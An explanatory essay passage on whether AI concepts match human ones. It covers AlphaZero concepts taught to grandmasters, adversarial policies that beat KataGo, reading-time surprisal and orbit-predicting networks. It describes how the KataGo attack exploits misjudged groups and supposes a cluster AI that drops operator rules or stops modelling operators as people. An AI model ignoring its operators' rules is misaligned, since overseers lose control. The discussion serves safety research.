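Their other finding is more relevant to a changing world. Classifiers trained on standard chess detected one concept with 84% accuracy in that game, but only 72% in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Classifiers trained on the variant did no better, though they had only 40 examples of each concept. The concept meant the same thing in both games, but the network represented it less clearly in the unfamiliar one.

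### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

AlphaZero also has concepts that people lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's network for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if examples of it could teach a weaker version of AlphaZero and AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did.

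Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
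| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since there were only four players, some puzzles may have been harder than others, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves.

Many of the new concepts combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small weakness near Black's king, then gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop to exploit that weakness much later. It still values a queen highly, but it doesn't follow the human rule of thumb against trading one for less. In the cluster, the AI might likewise stop following a rule such as "never restart a server while a scan is running", even if it kept every concept in the rule.

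### Go programs that misjudge living groups

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Beginners soon learn to judge whether a group is alive, but KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, sometimes gets this wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, describes an attack in which KataGo forms a ring of stones and leaves it unprotected until the opponent can capture all of it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

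According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the attacking programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat the attacking programs. KataGo's developer then trained it on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. After KataGo had more defensive training, another version of the attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which was examining 65,536 positions per move. People can easily handle the board shapes that all of these attacks create.

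Programs of this kind can have trouble with basic patterns as well as rare shapes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another such program, often mishandled ladders, which are zigzag chases that novices learn.

KataGo couldn't play so well if it misjudged most groups, so it must have something close to the concept "alive". It may have exactly our concept but apply it badly to rings, just as someone who knows what a prime number is may wrongly think 91 is prime. The consequences for safety are much the same either way. The rules of Go determine exactly which groups an opponent can capture, so "alive" is far less vague than "harm" or "principal". Yet even when KataGo had become much stronger than people, its judgements didn't match ours everywhere, and an opponent that searched for the mismatches found them.

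### Readers and larger language models

Researchers have also compared language models' predictions with people's expectations. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model gives the word based on the preceding text. People generally take longer to read words with high surprisal. Early studies found that the better a model predicted text, the better its surprisal values accounted for reading times.

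In 2022, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* described the opposite trend. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times* (Oh, 2023) found that most models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training, a tiny amount by current standards, and then moved away from human expectations. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extended the trend to brain scans and ruled out the possibility that large models had already seen the test texts. In 2026, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* reported that models predict reading times best when they behave much like n-gram models, which use only the last few words.

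One likely reason, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), is that large models predict rare words much better than people can. Suppose a small model gives an unusual surname a probability of 1 in 4,096 and a large one gives it 1 in 64. The surprisal falls from 12 bits to 6, but a reader who didn't expect the name slows down by the same amount in either case.

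These studies support the commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post who expected better predictors to stop thinking in human ways. But they are only weak evidence about concepts, because a model can predict differently from people and still share their concepts, just as a doctor who expects a diagnosis that surprises the patient still has the concept of the disease. The studies also test only a model's final predictions, and *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) argues that the resemblance to people remains inside the models.

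### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also predict very well without the concept a scientist would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the team trained it a little further to predict the force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions.

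They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law of gravitation. One formula included only one of the two masses and left out distance. A comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities directly recovered the correct law every time.

Models trained on the board game Othello took a similar shortcut. Their preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. It had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to choose a legal move. In chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found only a weak causal link between the board that a classifier reads from a model's activity and the legality of the model's moves. The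 cluster's AI could likewise treat two situations as the same because they usually call for the same command, even if a real operator is in charge in only one of them.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the orbit result depends on how the network learns. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did this poorly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. Their network then learned to fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it represented forces instead.

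The ellipse and the force are both human concepts, and both predict orbits. A network that could look back over a long history didn't need to represent forces, because it could predict the orbit by extending the curve. This fits Wentworth's argument from limited capacity, but it also supports the worry that systems with more memory are under less pressure to form compact concepts. An AI that could remember every command its operators had ever typed might predict the next one from the pattern, without representing the operators as people who want something.

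### Following concepts through training

The most direct way to test whether a concept lasts is to follow it through the training of one model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did this for grammar in Pythia-1B, a small language model, using a tool that finds features shared between saved copies of the model. It compared copies saved after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Early features tended to respond to particular words, while later ones responded to whole categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This change continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. Many of the features that faded were simple or hard to interpret.

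More training therefore brought Pythia closer to the concepts a linguist would use, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky's 2022 statement would suggest. But Pythia is small and learned only from text that people wrote. OLMo-3's moral directions moved far more at the start of fine-tuning than late in pretraining, which suggests that the kind of training may matter more than the amount. Neither study tracked the concept of a human, a principal or shutdown. The cluster's engineers would have most reason to recheck those concepts when they changed how the AI was trained.

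In late 2026, AI systems proved results that human mathematicians could not, and still wrote in human mathematical terms. This is limited evidence that concepts last as a model learns more, because the systems had learned from human papers and people had posed the problems. Their proofs also had to convince human readers, or software that relies on definitions people wrote, so a system that reasoned in quite different concepts would still have had to translate its proofs into human terms. It would be stronger evidence if separately trained systems kept introducing the same new definitions without anyone asking for them.
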